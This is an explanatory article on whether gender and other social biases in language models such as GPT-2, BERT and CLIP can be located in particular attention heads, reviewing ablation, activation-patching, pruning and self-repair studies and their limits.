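# Can a Social Bias in a Language Model Be Traced to Particular Attention Heads?

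## What does it mean to say that a bias comes from one attention head?

Language models learn from very large collections of human writing and reproduce many of the stereotypes in it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network computes its outputs, have tried to trace these stereotypes to particular parts of a model. A common candidate is the attention head, a small unit that moves information from one word to another. OpenAI's GPT-2 models, released in 2019, range from 144 heads in the smallest to 1,200 in the largest.

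In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) gave GPT-2 the words "The nurse said that" and measured the probabilities of the next word. The probability was 22.4% for "she" and 3.1% for "he". After "The man said that", it was 2.4% for "she" and 31.5% for "he". Suppose a researcher switches off one head, runs the nurse sentence again and finds that the probabilities of "she" and "he" are closer together. The researcher would naturally say that the bias was in that head. That claim can mean at least five things, and the experiment directly tests only one.

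### From a sentence to a score

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vectors then go through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how each layer takes in the current vector at a position, computes something from it, and adds the result back. The paper calls the running total the residual stream. The stream does no computing itself, but it carries each layer's output to the later layers.

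Each layer contains several attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). At the position of "that", a head gives a weight to every token up to that point, collects information from those tokens in proportion to the weights, and adds a transformed version to the residual stream at "that". The heads in a layer run in parallel, and each adds its output separately. One set of matrices determines the weights and another determines what the head copies, so a researcher can change either without changing the other. The MLP processes each position separately, so it can't move information between them. Since GPT-2 predicts the next word from the residual stream at "that", any information about the nurse has to get there through attention.

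After the last layer the model rescales the vector to a standard size, a step known as the final normalisation, and multiplies it by a matrix with one column for each token in the vocabulary. This yields a raw score, or logit, for every possible next token, and a function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities. In the notation of McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, lightly simplified, the logit of a word $w$ is

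$$\text{logit}(w) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\Big(e + \sum_c o_c\Big)\,G\,u_w$$

Here $e$ is the token's starting vector, $o_c$ is what component $c$ added at the last position, $\sigma$ is the size of the summed vector, $G$ is a fixed scaling learned in training, and $u_w$ is the column for $w$. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses the same sum, without the normalisation, to divide a prediction among heads and MLPs. The division is exact only while $\sigma$ stays fixed. But $\sigma$ depends on the whole sum, so removing one head slightly rescales every other component's contribution.

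### A number for the bias

The simplest measure of the nurse stereotype is the logit margin between the two pronouns:

$$m = \text{logit}(\textit{she}) - \text{logit}(\textit{he}) = \ln\frac{p(\textit{she})}{p(\textit{he})}$$

For GPT-2, the margin is about 1.98 after "The nurse said that" and about −2.57 after "The man said that". Vig and colleagues used the probability ratio, with the anti-stereotypical word in the numerator, so 1 means no preference and the nurse sentence scores 0.14. The two measures hold the same information, but the margin is easier to divide among components because their contributions to it add up when $\sigma$ is fixed. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend it over raw probabilities for a related reason. A component that adds 2 to a logit can raise a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on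 the starting probability. The margin is also unaffected by anything that raises the logits of all pronouns equally.

The difference between two answers' scores can be a misleading measure of bias. An intervention that simply damages the model tends to flatten its predictions, which shrinks the difference and can look like the removal of a stereotype. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the individual scores as well.

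One sentence is also not enough to measure a bias. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026) had ten instruction-tuned models choose between "he", "she" and "they" for 60 occupations. Nine of the ten chose "she" for a nurse. But one of the nine, OLMo-2-7B, also chose "she" for nearly every other occupation, including engineer, firefighter and surgeon, so its choice for a nurse reveals very little about how it treats nurses in particular. The smaller OLMo-2-1B chose "he" for all 60. Bias measures therefore compare paired prompts that differ in one respect, and take the difference between their margins. What that difference measures depends on the pair. In GPT-2, the difference between "nurse" and "man" is 4.55, but part of that is ordinary English, since a man is usually "he". Comparing "nurse" with another occupation instead would give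 a cleaner measure of what the model associates with jobs.

Researchers mostly take their pairs from published test sets. *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2018) introduced WinoBias, a set of sentences about people named by occupation, with pronouns that fit or break the stereotype. The three systems tested for working out whom a pronoun refers to scored an average of 21.1 points higher on F1, a measure of accuracy, when the pronoun fit the stereotype. StereoSet gives a model a stereotyped, an anti-stereotyped and an unrelated way to complete the same context. CrowS-Pairs contains pairs of sentences that differ mainly in the social group they mention. The score from each test set stands in for a social judgement that a certain association is a stereotype and an objectionable one, and how well it does so is a separate question.

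### Removing a head, or swapping its output

Ablating a head means overwriting its output while the model runs, and the researcher has to choose the replacement. Zero ablation uses zeros. Many heads add roughly the same vector for every sentence, and later layers have adapted to it, so zeroing the head removes this constant along with whatever the head contributed about nurses. Mean ablation uses the head's average output over a dataset, which keeps the constant and removes what is particular to the sentence. Resample ablation uses the head's output on another sentence. This is a value the head really produces, but it can depend heavily on which sentence is chosen. McGrath and colleagues found substantial variation among replacements drawn from 15 alternative prompts.

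Results can depend heavily on this choice. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) cites a finding by Li and Janson that the three replacements can give results that differ by a factor of three. In the paper's own experiments, changing the replacement hardly affected measurements of whether components were necessary, but it changed measurements of whether they were sufficient severalfold. A report of a head's effect is therefore incomplete unless it states the replacement value.

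Activation patching is a more controlled relative of resample ablation, in which the researcher picks the other sentence on purpose. For the nurse it would go like this:

1. Run "The man said that" and save the output of every head.
2. Run "The nurse said that", but overwrite one head's output with the saved one.
3. Record how far the margin moves from 1.98 towards −2.57.
4. Repeat for each head in turn.

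The procedure picks out components that respond to the difference between the two sentences. A head that helps the model predict that a pronoun comes next would do the same in both, so patching it would change nothing. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the choice of measure and how the contrasting input is constructed can also change the conclusion, in models of up to six billion parameters.

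The direction of patching also matters. Patching an activation from the contrasting sentence into the original, which Heimersheim and Nanda call noising, tests whether that activation is necessary for the behaviour. Denoising patches an activation from the original into the contrasting sentence and tests whether it is enough to restore the behaviour. They illustrate the difference with logic gates. If an output requires both A and B, noising either one breaks it, but denoising only one doesn't restore it. If either A or B is enough, denoising one restores the output, but noising only one changes nothing.

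A null result from a single patch is therefore weak evidence. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these methods for non-experts, describes a patch from an Eiffel Tower prompt into a Colosseum prompt and concludes that if the output does not change, the relevant information "was encoded elsewhere". This does not follow, because the patched activation may hold half of what the model needs to answer "Paris", while the other half still comes from the Colosseum prompt.

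### Direct, indirect and total effect

A change to a head can reach the output by two routes. The head's own addition to the residual stream goes straight into the final sum, and later heads and MLPs may also take that addition as input and produce something different because of it. To separate the routes, McGrath and colleagues treat the network as a causal model. Every component is a variable, and the notation $\text{do}(Z = z')$ means that a researcher sets variable $Z$ to $z'$ by force. Let $Y$ be the margin, $u$ the prompt, $Z$ the head's output with normal value $z$, and $M$ all the other components between input and output, with normal values $m$. Let $\tilde m$ be the values that those components take when the head is ablated. Then:

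$$\text{Total} = Y(u \mid \text{do}(Z = z')) - Y(u)$$

$$\text{Direct} = Y(u \mid \text{do}(Z = z',\, M = m)) - Y(u)$$

$$\text{Indirect} = Y(u \mid \text{do}(Z = z,\, M = \tilde m)) - Y(u)$$

The total effect comes from ablating the head and letting everything downstream respond. The direct effect comes from ablating the head while holding everything else at its normal values. The indirect effect comes from keeping the head's output normal while setting the later components to the values they would have had after the ablation. The direct and indirect effects add up to the total when $\sigma$ is fixed.

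In an invented example with a margin close to GPT-2's, head A is in an early layer and head B is in a later one. The researcher mean-ablates head A, whose average contribution over many occupations is 0.2.

| Component, at the position of "that" | Contribution to the margin, intact model | After ablating head A |
|---|---|---|
| Starting vector | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Head A | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Head B | 0.4 | 0.4 |
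| Last MLP | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Margin | 2.0 | 1.0 |

The direct effect is 0.2 − 1.2 = −1.0. Head B and the MLP do not respond to the change, so the indirect effect is zero and the total effect is also −1.0. "She" goes from 7.4 times as likely as "he" to 2.7 times as likely. In this model, a researcher could work out the effect of the ablation from the intact run alone. If head B instead depends on head A, and its contribution drops from 0.4 to 0.1 after the ablation, the direct effect is still −1.0 but the total effect is −1.3. Later components can also change in the opposite direction and offset part of the loss, which researchers call self-repair.

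Vig and colleagues use the same three terms slightly differently. Their treatment is a change to the prompt, such as replacing "nurse" with "man", and the total effect is everything that this change does to the bias ratio. The indirect effect through a head is the change in the bias ratio when the prompt stays the same and only that head takes the value it would have had under the other prompt. Later layers can still respond, so in the terms of McGrath and colleagues this is the *total* effect of changing the head. In their experiments on heads, Vig and colleagues replaced the attention weights and let the head compute its output from them. This measures the effect of changing which words the head draws on, which need not equal the effect of removing the head's output.

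### Five things the claim can mean

**The head writes the biased signal.** On this reading, the head adds a vector at "that" which raises "she" relative to "he". A researcher can estimate this direct effect from one ordinary run by multiplying the head's output by the difference between the unembedding columns for "she" and "he", a technique called direct logit attribution. The technique assumes that what a head writes remains intact through the final layer. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) describes a four-layer transformer in which later components erase what earlier ones wrote, so the technique attributes to a head a signal that never reaches the output. The technique can also miss a head completely. A head that gathers gender associations at "nurse", for a later head to carry to "that", has no direct effect on the next word, even if the stereotype depends heavily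 on it.

**The behaviour needs the head.** Ablation tests this, and the relevant quantity is the total effect. Kadem and Zheng (2026) review such experiments in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* and say that current methods mainly establish that a component is necessary, and leave open whether it explains the behaviour. A behaviour can also depend on a head only in part. In the table above, half the margin remains without head A.

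The claim can mean that one head alone is enough to produce the bias. Denoising is the usual test, but it doesn't show that the head works alone. Heimersheim and Nanda give a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination by raising the score for "Prize". Restoring the neuron's activation brings the answer back, even though the neuron normally depends on the head, because the restored value already includes the information that the head copied. Similarly, a late head that restores "she" when patched may be passing on an association that earlier layers formed. A stricter test would keep the one head and ablate all the others, but this would take the model far from its normal state and make the result depend even more on the replacement values.

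**The head contains readable demographic information.** Researchers check this with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict, say, gender from the head's output. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it or that it affects the model's behaviour. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (Fuentes and Mueller, 2026) found that a user's gender, race and socioeconomic status shifted several models' internal representation of that user's expertise, even where tests of the models' answers detected no disparity. Intervening on those representations could change the models' behaviour.

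*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) provides the best recent evidence that some of these claims can be true of a head while others are false, although it tested tasks such as arithmetic, comparisons and dates rather than social bias. In Qwen2.5-7B, ablating a set of five heads lowered the log-probability of correct answers about clock times by 1.875, against at most 0.486 for other kinds of question. Classifiers could read task information from the heads, and restoring the leading head's activations over the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. By the usual standards, that head computes with times. Quirke then moved its activation from an addition question into a subtraction question to see whether the model would start adding. The log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209, but it rose by 1.338 when the activation came from a prompt that called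 for the same computation as the target question. The head was carrying broad information about the context, not anything specific to addition. None of the heads he tested for transfer in three models passed cleanly, though he notes that his control experiments do not prove the test would have detected every real case.

The same control would be easy to run on the nurse sentence. If a head carries "this occupation is female", inserting its output from the nurse sentence into a neutral sentence should raise the probability of "she" more than inserting its output from a matched sentence about a carpenter. If both raise it equally, the head matters for some other reason.

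**Changing the head is a good repair.** This is the claim with practical consequences, and none of the tests so far supplies the evidence it needs. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) cites earlier findings that locating a behaviour causally does not straightforwardly show where to edit a model, and that edits often have unintended effects. A head that makes "she" more likely after "nurse" might also make "he" more likely after "man". Removing it would then reduce the bias score but also damage ordinary pronoun use. Anyone who proposes the removal as a fix should at least run the prompt "The man said that" afterwards and check that "he" is still much more likely than "she".

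## Which heads have been linked to social bias, and on what evidence?

Researchers have linked particular attention heads to gender bias in GPT-2, BERT, Llama 2 and the image model CLIP, and some have also looked for heads linked to racial, religious and age bias. Most of the studies score every head for bias and then switch off the highest-scoring ones, a procedure that *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026), an audit of a newer method called DiffHeads, describes in general terms. Switching off these heads usually lowers the bias score, and in several studies switching off random heads does not. But the studies identify different heads, even when they examine the same model.

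### Swapping gender in GPT-2

This line of work began in 2020 with Vig and colleagues, who used two interventions. Set-gender replaces an occupation with a gendered word, such as "nurse" with "man". Swap-gender changes a pronoun. For example, the prompt "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she" can continue with "was caring", which fits the nurse, or "was screaming", which fits the farmer. If the model associates nurses with women, changing "she" to "he" should make "was screaming" more likely.

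Let $y(u)$ be their bias ratio for prompt $u$, with the anti-stereotypical continuation in the numerator. Let $x$ be the intervention and $z$ the value of one component. The three effects are averages over prompts:

$$\text{Total} = \mathbb{E}_u\left[\frac{y_{x}(u)}{y_{\text{null}}(u)} - 1\right]$$

$$\text{Direct} = \mathbb{E}_u\left[\frac{y_{x,\,z_{\text{null}}(u)}(u)}{y_{\text{null}}(u)} - 1\right]$$

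$$\text{Indirect} = \mathbb{E}_u\left[\frac{y_{\text{null},\,z_{x}(u)}(u)}{y_{\text{null}}(u)} - 1\right]$$

"Null" means that the prompt stays the same. To measure the direct effect, Vig and colleagues changed the prompt but kept the component at its original value. To measure the indirect effect, they kept the original prompt but gave the component the value it takes under the changed prompt. They ranked heads by the indirect effect.

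For the nurse sentence, the total effect is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. But that sentence is from their experiments on neurons. They tested heads only with swap-gender, on WinoBias and a similar test set called Winogender, where the effects were far smaller. In GPT-2 small, swapping the pronoun in the WinoBias sentences raised the ratio by 25% on average. That average covers only the 87 sentences left after they dropped those with a negative or very small total effect. Across all 160 sentences, the average was 11.5%.

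A few of the model's 144 heads, mostly in the middle layers, had much larger indirect effects than the rest. Vig and colleagues then changed several heads together, adding at each step the head that increased the effect most. Changing ten heads was enough to match the effect of changing all 144, and the first six heads added were in layers 4 and 5. They also found the effect concentrated in a few heads in the larger GPT-2 models and in two other next-word predictors, Transformer-XL and XLNet, but not in a GPT-2 with random weights. In BERT-large, which fills in blanks, they found this concentration with one method of scoring the continuations but not with another.

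This is good evidence that the effect is concentrated. The other 134 heads may still affect the result, because many heads reduced the effect and the figure for all 144 is a net result. The sum of the single-head effects differed from the joint effect by only 0.7% to 11.3%, depending on the model, which suggests that the heads worked mostly independently on this task.

The three heads with the largest effects had recognisable attention patterns. Head 10 in layer 5 gave most of its weight to the stereotypical candidate, such as the nurse when the pronoun was "she". Head 8 in the same layer weighted the words just after that candidate, and head 6 in layer 4 weighted the other person in the sentence. These heads seem to work out whom a pronoun refers to, which the model has to do whether or not it is biased.

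Chintam, Beloch and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias*, returned to GPT-2 small with the occupation prompts that Vig and colleagues had used for neurons. They replaced each head's output at the last word with its output from the gender-swapped sentence, and compared three ways of selecting the most important heads:

- Causal mediation analysis takes the ten heads with the largest individual indirect effects.
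- ACDC, an automated method for finding circuits, tests the connections between components and cuts those that make little difference to the pronoun probabilities.
- DiffMask+, their own method, learns a number $m$ between 0 and 1 for each head and replaces its output $h$ with $(1-m)h + m\tilde h$, where $\tilde h$ is the output from the swapped sentence. Training rewards masks that flip the pronoun while changing few heads and disturbing the model's other predictions as little as possible.

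All three methods ranked the same five heads in their top ten. Two random sets of ten would share fewer than one head on average, so the overlap is unlikely to be chance. However, the methods all used the same prompts and the same kind of swap.

Chintam and colleagues then retrained only the selected heads on 25,844 sentences with equal numbers of masculine and feminine pronouns. As a control, they retrained ten random heads that none of the methods had picked. The bias scores below are the share of cases in which the model preferred the stereotyped version, so 0.50 means no preference. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text.

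| Parts retrained | CrowS-Pairs | WinoBias | Occupation prompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 23.7 |
| Ten random heads | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 27.7 |
| Causal mediation heads | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 27.6 |
| DiffMask+ heads | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 27.8 |
| Last four attention layers | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 26.7 |
| Whole model | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 34.2 |

On CrowS-Pairs, the selected heads clearly did better than the random ones. On WinoBias, the random heads did slightly better, though neither change was statistically significant. The choice of heads therefore made a visible difference for only one of these two kinds of gender bias. Retraining a head, unlike removing it, can teach it to counteract a bias that arises somewhere else.

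### Scoring heads by removing them

Zayed, Mordido and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness-Aware Structured Pruning in Transformers*, took the most direct approach. They removed each head in turn and recorded the change in bias:

$$z_{\text{bias}}(h) = \text{bias}(\text{full model}) - \text{bias}(\text{model without } h)$$

They measured bias by the toxicity of the model's text rather than its use of pronouns. They gave the model prompts such as "I'm a trans girl" or "I love being Jewish" and had a classifier rate how toxic its continuations were. The bias is the sum of each group's distance from the average toxicity. If continuations about trans people score 0.6 and those about gay people 0.8, the average is 0.7 and the bias is 0.2.

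A damaged model can do well on this measure. *Attention Pruning* (Dasu, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) points out that meaningless text has low bias by default. Zayed and colleagues guarded against this by also scoring each head's effect on perplexity. They protected the heads that mattered most for predicting text (the top 30% in five of the six models), then removed those with the highest bias scores from the rest.

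Zayed and colleagues' pruning method reduced gender bias in all six models, including by 8% in the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2, 19.5% in GPT-2 and 39.5% in one of two GPT-Neo models, with only a slight loss in performance. They scored the heads on a fifth of the prompts and tested the result on the rest, whereas several later studies did not separate the two. They also compared their method with random removal and standard ways of choosing heads to prune. Random removal is a poor comparison because it often broke the model. Removing the heads that mattered least for perplexity is a better one because it leaves a working model, and it did not consistently reduce bias. The bias scores therefore did more than identify heads the model could do without.

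Zayed and colleagues also tested whether the same heads affect different biases. In GPT-2, head 136 was among the top 20% for all five biases they tested (gender, race, religion, nationality and sexual orientation), and head 133 was for four of them. If 20% of heads were picked at random for each bias, on average about one head would be picked for exactly four biases, but only 0.05 heads for all five, so the result for head 136 is more striking. Head scores were also positively correlated for most pairs of biases, with religion as the exception. This overlap may arise because all five measures use the same toxicity classifier, so a head that makes the model's language coarser in general could widen the gaps between groups in every category.

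Scores for single heads may not predict the effect of removing several at once, as Zayed and colleagues note. Dasu and colleagues therefore searched for whole sets of heads. Llama 2 has 1,024 heads and $2^{1024}$ possible sets, far too many to test at about 13 minutes each. They measured the bias and perplexity of tens of thousands of random sets in each of the same six models, trained small neural networks to predict both values for any set, and used the predictions to search for better sets. In four of the six models, the resulting sets had both lower bias and lower perplexity than the ones chosen from single-head scores. Choosing heads by their individual scores can therefore reduce bias without finding the best set to remove.

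### Ranking heads by gradient

Removing every head in turn is slow, and a gradient gives a cheaper estimate. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bias A-head?*, multiplied each head's output by a number $m$, normally 1, and calculated how fast the bias would change as $m$ changed:

$$b_h = \frac{\partial\,|\text{SEAT}|}{\partial m_h}$$

SEAT, the Sentence Encoder Association Test, compares the model's internal vectors for words. The score is large if, for example, the vector for "emotional" lies closer to those for feminine words and the vector for a male-stereotyped word lies closer to those for masculine words. A positive $b_h$ means that turning the head down slightly should reduce the bias. Removing the head completely is a much bigger change, so we need to test whether that also reduces the bias.

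Yang and colleagues ran that test on BERT-base, which has 144 heads. Masking the three heads with the highest scores lowered SEAT from 1.35 to 1.21, a modest reduction of about 10%, and barely affected the model's language performance. Masking three random heads gave a SEAT of 1.36. Masking the three heads with the most negative scores raised it to 1.39, so the sign of the score was informative as well as its size. Masking all 45 heads with positive scores reduced SEAT no further than masking the top three and did far more damage to the model.

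They had used SEAT both to choose the heads and to test them, so they repeated the test with a different measure. They had BERT fill the blank in sentences like "___ is emotional" and compared the probabilities of "she" and "he", after correcting for how likely each word is anyway. The bias linking men with mathematics and women with the arts fell from 1.23 to 0.71 after they masked 15 heads. The bias for science against the arts fell from 0.97 to 0.33, but only after they masked 40. For career against family, masking the top ten heads changed nothing, and masking all 45 raised the bias from 1.39 to 1.57. The second measure partly supports the ranking, and the best number of heads to mask differs by stereotype.

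In another experiment, Yang and colleagues took 500 sentences with gender stereotypes from a Reddit forum and swapped the gendered words, turning "women are emotional" into "men are emotional". In both BERT and GPT-2, the heads with positive scores put more weight on the link between the gendered word and the stereotype in the original sentences than in the swapped ones. The other heads showed no significant difference. This is independent evidence that the selected heads respond to stereotyped pairings, although a difference in attention may not affect the model's answers. *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026), which looks for such heads in GPT-2 small and Llama 3.2, describes the findings as a sign that heads can be "compact carriers of biased information".

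If a head carries a stereotype along with other things, switching it off removes both. Jahan (2026), in *Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads*, proposes a narrower repair called ROBIN. It starts from pairs of WinoBias sentences that differ only in their pronouns, and works as follows:

1. For every sentence, calculate how sensitive the model's confidence in the pronoun is to each head's attention weights.
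2. Score each head by combining the average of these sensitivities with the average of their squares, so that a head can rank high either by responding a little to many sentences or strongly to a few. Select the top 20.
3. For each selected head, record how its output differs between the "he" and "she" versions of up to 400 pairs, and find the four directions $V$ in which it differs most.
4. When the model runs on new text, replace the head's output $x$ with $x - V^\top V x$, which removes those four directions and leaves the rest.

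Jahan measured bias as the average absolute difference between the probabilities of the two pronouns, multiplied by 100. The table compares ROBIN with a method that zeroes 20 heads ranked by average sensitivity alone. The two methods selected mostly the same heads, so the differences come mainly from what each method does to them.

| Model | WinoBias gap, original | Heads zeroed | ROBIN | Perplexity, original | Heads zeroed | ROBIN |
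|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 45.97 | 20.73 | 19.14 | 12.11 | 13.43 | 11.98 |
| DistilBERT | 10.78 | 2.15 | 2.51 | 13.56 | 25.16 | 14.48 |
| GPT-2 | 15.34 | 10.50 | 9.78 | 71.35 | 96.31 | 75.59 |
| DistilGPT-2 | 14.65 | 4.49 | 6.95 | 126.23 | 311.88 | 135.29 |

ROBIN reduced the gap by more than half in three of the four models and did much less damage than zeroing. It is a clear improvement as a repair for this particular score, but weaker as evidence about where the bias is. The sensitivity score covers both versions of each sentence, so a head that helps predict pronouns of any kind will rank high. The gap has a similar problem, because a change that halves the probabilities of both "he" and "she" also halves the gap, even though the model still prefers one over the other as strongly as before.

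The experiment also lacks a random-head control, and Jahan used WinoBias to rank the heads, find the four directions and measure the result. On StereoSet, a separate check where a score of 50 means no preference for stereotypes, all three models moved further from 50 after the repair. BERT went from 54.75 to 55.75, GPT-2 from 60.16 to 61.68 and DistilGPT-2 from 61.87 to 62.63. Scores for individual categories moved in both directions. Jahan bases no main claim on StereoSet and says that ROBIN offers candidate locations, "not a causal explanation or a complete fairness assessment".

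### An image model with one dominant head

The study with the clearest control is about images. In *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026) examined a version of CLIP, a model that represents pictures and captions as vectors in the same space, so a head's output can be compared directly with the vectors for "woman" or "nurse". Using 25,416 photographs of people in 42 occupations, they looked for heads whose output for pictures of an occupation leaned towards one gender, and mean-ablated them.

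The measure of bias was Cramér's $V$, which is 0 if the predicted occupation is unrelated to gender and 1 if the relation is as strong as possible. With two genders, it is $\sqrt{\chi^2/N}$, where $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared statistic for the table of gender against predicted occupation and $N$ is the number of images. Ablating four of the model's 384 heads lowered the average $V$ from 0.381 to 0.362 and raised accuracy from 64.30% to 64.72%. Ablating each of ten random sets of four heads from the same layers left $V$ at 0.381 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.002.

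The effect is small but well outside the range of the random sets. The comparison somewhat overstates the evidence for these heads. Yasser and colleagues tried 2,400 combinations of selection thresholds and chose the one that gave the lowest $V$ on the same images, but did no such search for the random sets. A fairer control would search through many random sets in the same way and keep the one with the lowest $V$. Yasser and colleagues acknowledge the circularity, and note that the ranking of heads doesn't use the ablation results.

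The effect on photographs of doctors was also much larger than the average. The original model classified 78.2% of female doctors as nurses, compared with 39.4% of male doctors. Ablating the four heads lowered the figure for women to 55.3% and raised the share of women correctly classified as doctors from 13.4% to 29.6%. The results for men hardly changed. Most of the effect came from head 4 in the last layer. Ablating that head alone lowered $V$ for doctors by 0.162, compared with 0.187 for all four.

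Yasser and colleagues describe this as 87% of the reduction, but such percentages are unreliable here because the four heads' effects partly overlap. Their separate effects add up to a reduction of 0.246, about a third more than their joint effect. Head 4 is still clearly the most important of the four.

The repair lowered accuracy on photographs of nurses by 5.4 percentage points, because the heads that led the model to classify female doctors as nurses had also helped it recognise nurses. For age bias, the same procedure selected three heads, and ablating them reduced $V$ only from 0.224 to 0.222. For security guards, the occupation with the greatest age bias, ablation slightly increased the bias. Either age bias is more spread out in this model or the method is bad at finding it.

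### Do the studies name the same heads?

GPT-2 small is the best place to compare the results, because several of the studies examined it.

| Study | Model | Bias measured | Where the selected heads are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vig and colleagues | GPT-2 small | Whom a pronoun refers to | Middle layers, mainly 4 and 5 |
| Chintam and colleagues | GPT-2 small | "He" or "she" after an occupation | Mostly the last four layers |
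| Zayed and colleagues | GPT-2 small | Differences in toxicity between groups | Heads 133 and 136 recur across biases |
| Yang and colleagues | BERT-base | Associations between word vectors | All layers |
| Yasser and colleagues | CLIP | Occupation predicted from a photograph | Last three layers, mainly one head in the last |

If Zayed and colleagues number the heads layer by layer, heads 133 and 136 are both in GPT-2's last layer. That is closer to the late layers that Chintam and colleagues found than to the middle layers that Vig and colleagues found. The match is only rough, because it doesn't show that Zayed and Chintam's studies picked the same heads. The heads found in CLIP are also in late layers, partly because Yasser and colleagues concentrated on the last four.

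Chintam and colleagues attribute their disagreement with Vig and colleagues to the different datasets, and the two tasks do differ. In the WinoBias sentences, the pronoun is already there and the model has to connect it with one of two people. After "The nurse said that", the model has to bring gender information from "nurse" to the last word and use it to choose a pronoun. Different heads could easily do these two tasks. The interventions also differed, since Vig and colleagues replaced only a head's attention weights, while Chintam and colleagues replaced its output. A fair test of the dataset explanation would run both interventions on both datasets.

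Methods therefore agree closely only when they share a task and an intervention. Jahan's three rankings fit this pattern, since they have 15 to 20 of their top 20 heads in common and all come from the same gradients. These results are more consistent with different groups of heads affecting different tests than with a single group behind gender bias in general.

### What the experiments leave untested

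Among these studies, only Chintam and colleagues tested directly whether their repair damaged ordinary uses of gender. They checked whether the model still matched words like "herself" to the right person, and its accuracy stayed at about 95% after they retrained the selected heads. The other language-model studies relied on general measures such as perplexity, which could miss such damage because gendered words make up a small part of ordinary text.

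The evidence also comes mostly from old and small models. The newest model in the pruning experiments is Llama 2, from 2023, and Jahan's 2026 study uses BERT, GPT-2 and their smaller versions. Zayed and colleagues reduced bias least in Llama 2, the largest model they tested. One result doesn't establish a trend, but it is a reason for caution about applying the findings to current systems.

Finally, most of the rankings score one head at a time while leaving all the others in place. If either of two heads is enough to produce the stereotyped answer, both get low scores. The top-ranked heads are those that other heads cannot easily replace, and they may not be the ones that contribute most to the bias in the intact model.

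## Why can removing an important head change so little?

Most of the bias studies rank a head by how far a score moves when researchers remove or alter that head. A head can do a lot in the intact model and still rank low, either because other components already do the same job (redundancy) or because later components change what they do to compensate for the missing head (self-repair). Most of the evidence on both comes from tasks with no social content, such as completing a sentence with the right name or recalling a fact.

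### Telling redundancy from self-repair

In the invented nurse example, head A contributes 1.2 to a margin of 2.0 in favour of "she", and mean ablation cuts that contribution to 0.2. Two things could happen next:

| Component | Intact model | Head A ablated, nothing responds | Head A ablated, later components respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting vector | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Head A | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
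| Head B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Last MLP | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Margin | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

If the other components' contributions stay the same, the margin halves, but "she" is still 2.7 times as likely as "he" because those components already made it more likely. A researcher who recorded only which pronoun was more likely would see no effect. If head B and the MLP add more than before, the margin itself falls by only 0.3.

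Redundancy can also keep the margin from dropping. If either of two early heads is enough to pass on the association between "nurse" and "female", removing one leaves the margin at 2.0, even though the later components behave as before. To distinguish redundancy from self-repair, a researcher has to compare what the later components contribute before and after the removal.

Early work on pruning did not make that comparison. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) cite *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (Michel, Levy and Neubig, 2019), which showed that researchers could remove individual heads without much loss of performance, a result that fits both explanations.

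The size of the effect can also depend on how it is measured. Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, zeroed a group of heads in the model Pythia 1B and compared the effect with that of zeroing five random groups of the same size. On ordinary text, the raw score of the correct next word fell by 52.5 standard deviations more than in the random groups, but the loss, which measures overall prediction error, rose by only 1.95 standard deviations more. Xu attributes this to later pathways partly rebuilding what the heads had supplied. But the ablation may also have lowered the scores of many words together, which would reduce the correct word's raw score and leave its probability almost unchanged. Measuring the difference between two answers' scores avoids this problem because a drop shared by both cancels out. Five controls are also too few to estimate a standard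 deviation well, so the exact multiples mean little.

### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

The best-known case of self-repair comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small finishes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". In this task, called indirect object identification, the right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, and the main competitor is "John", the subject. A model can solve it by finding the names, discarding the one that appears twice, and outputting the other.

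Over 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small scored the right name above the subject's name 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference (another term for logit margin) of 3.56. Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to a circuit of 26 heads. Three name mover heads near the end of the circuit, in layers 9 and 10, attend to the name that appears once and copy it to the output.

They found the name movers by path patching, which replaces what a head sends along chosen routes with what it would send on another input. Here they patched the routes from one head to the output that pass through no other head, so the result is close to that head's direct effect, although the MLPs could still respond. The three name movers raised the correct name's advantage more than any other heads did.

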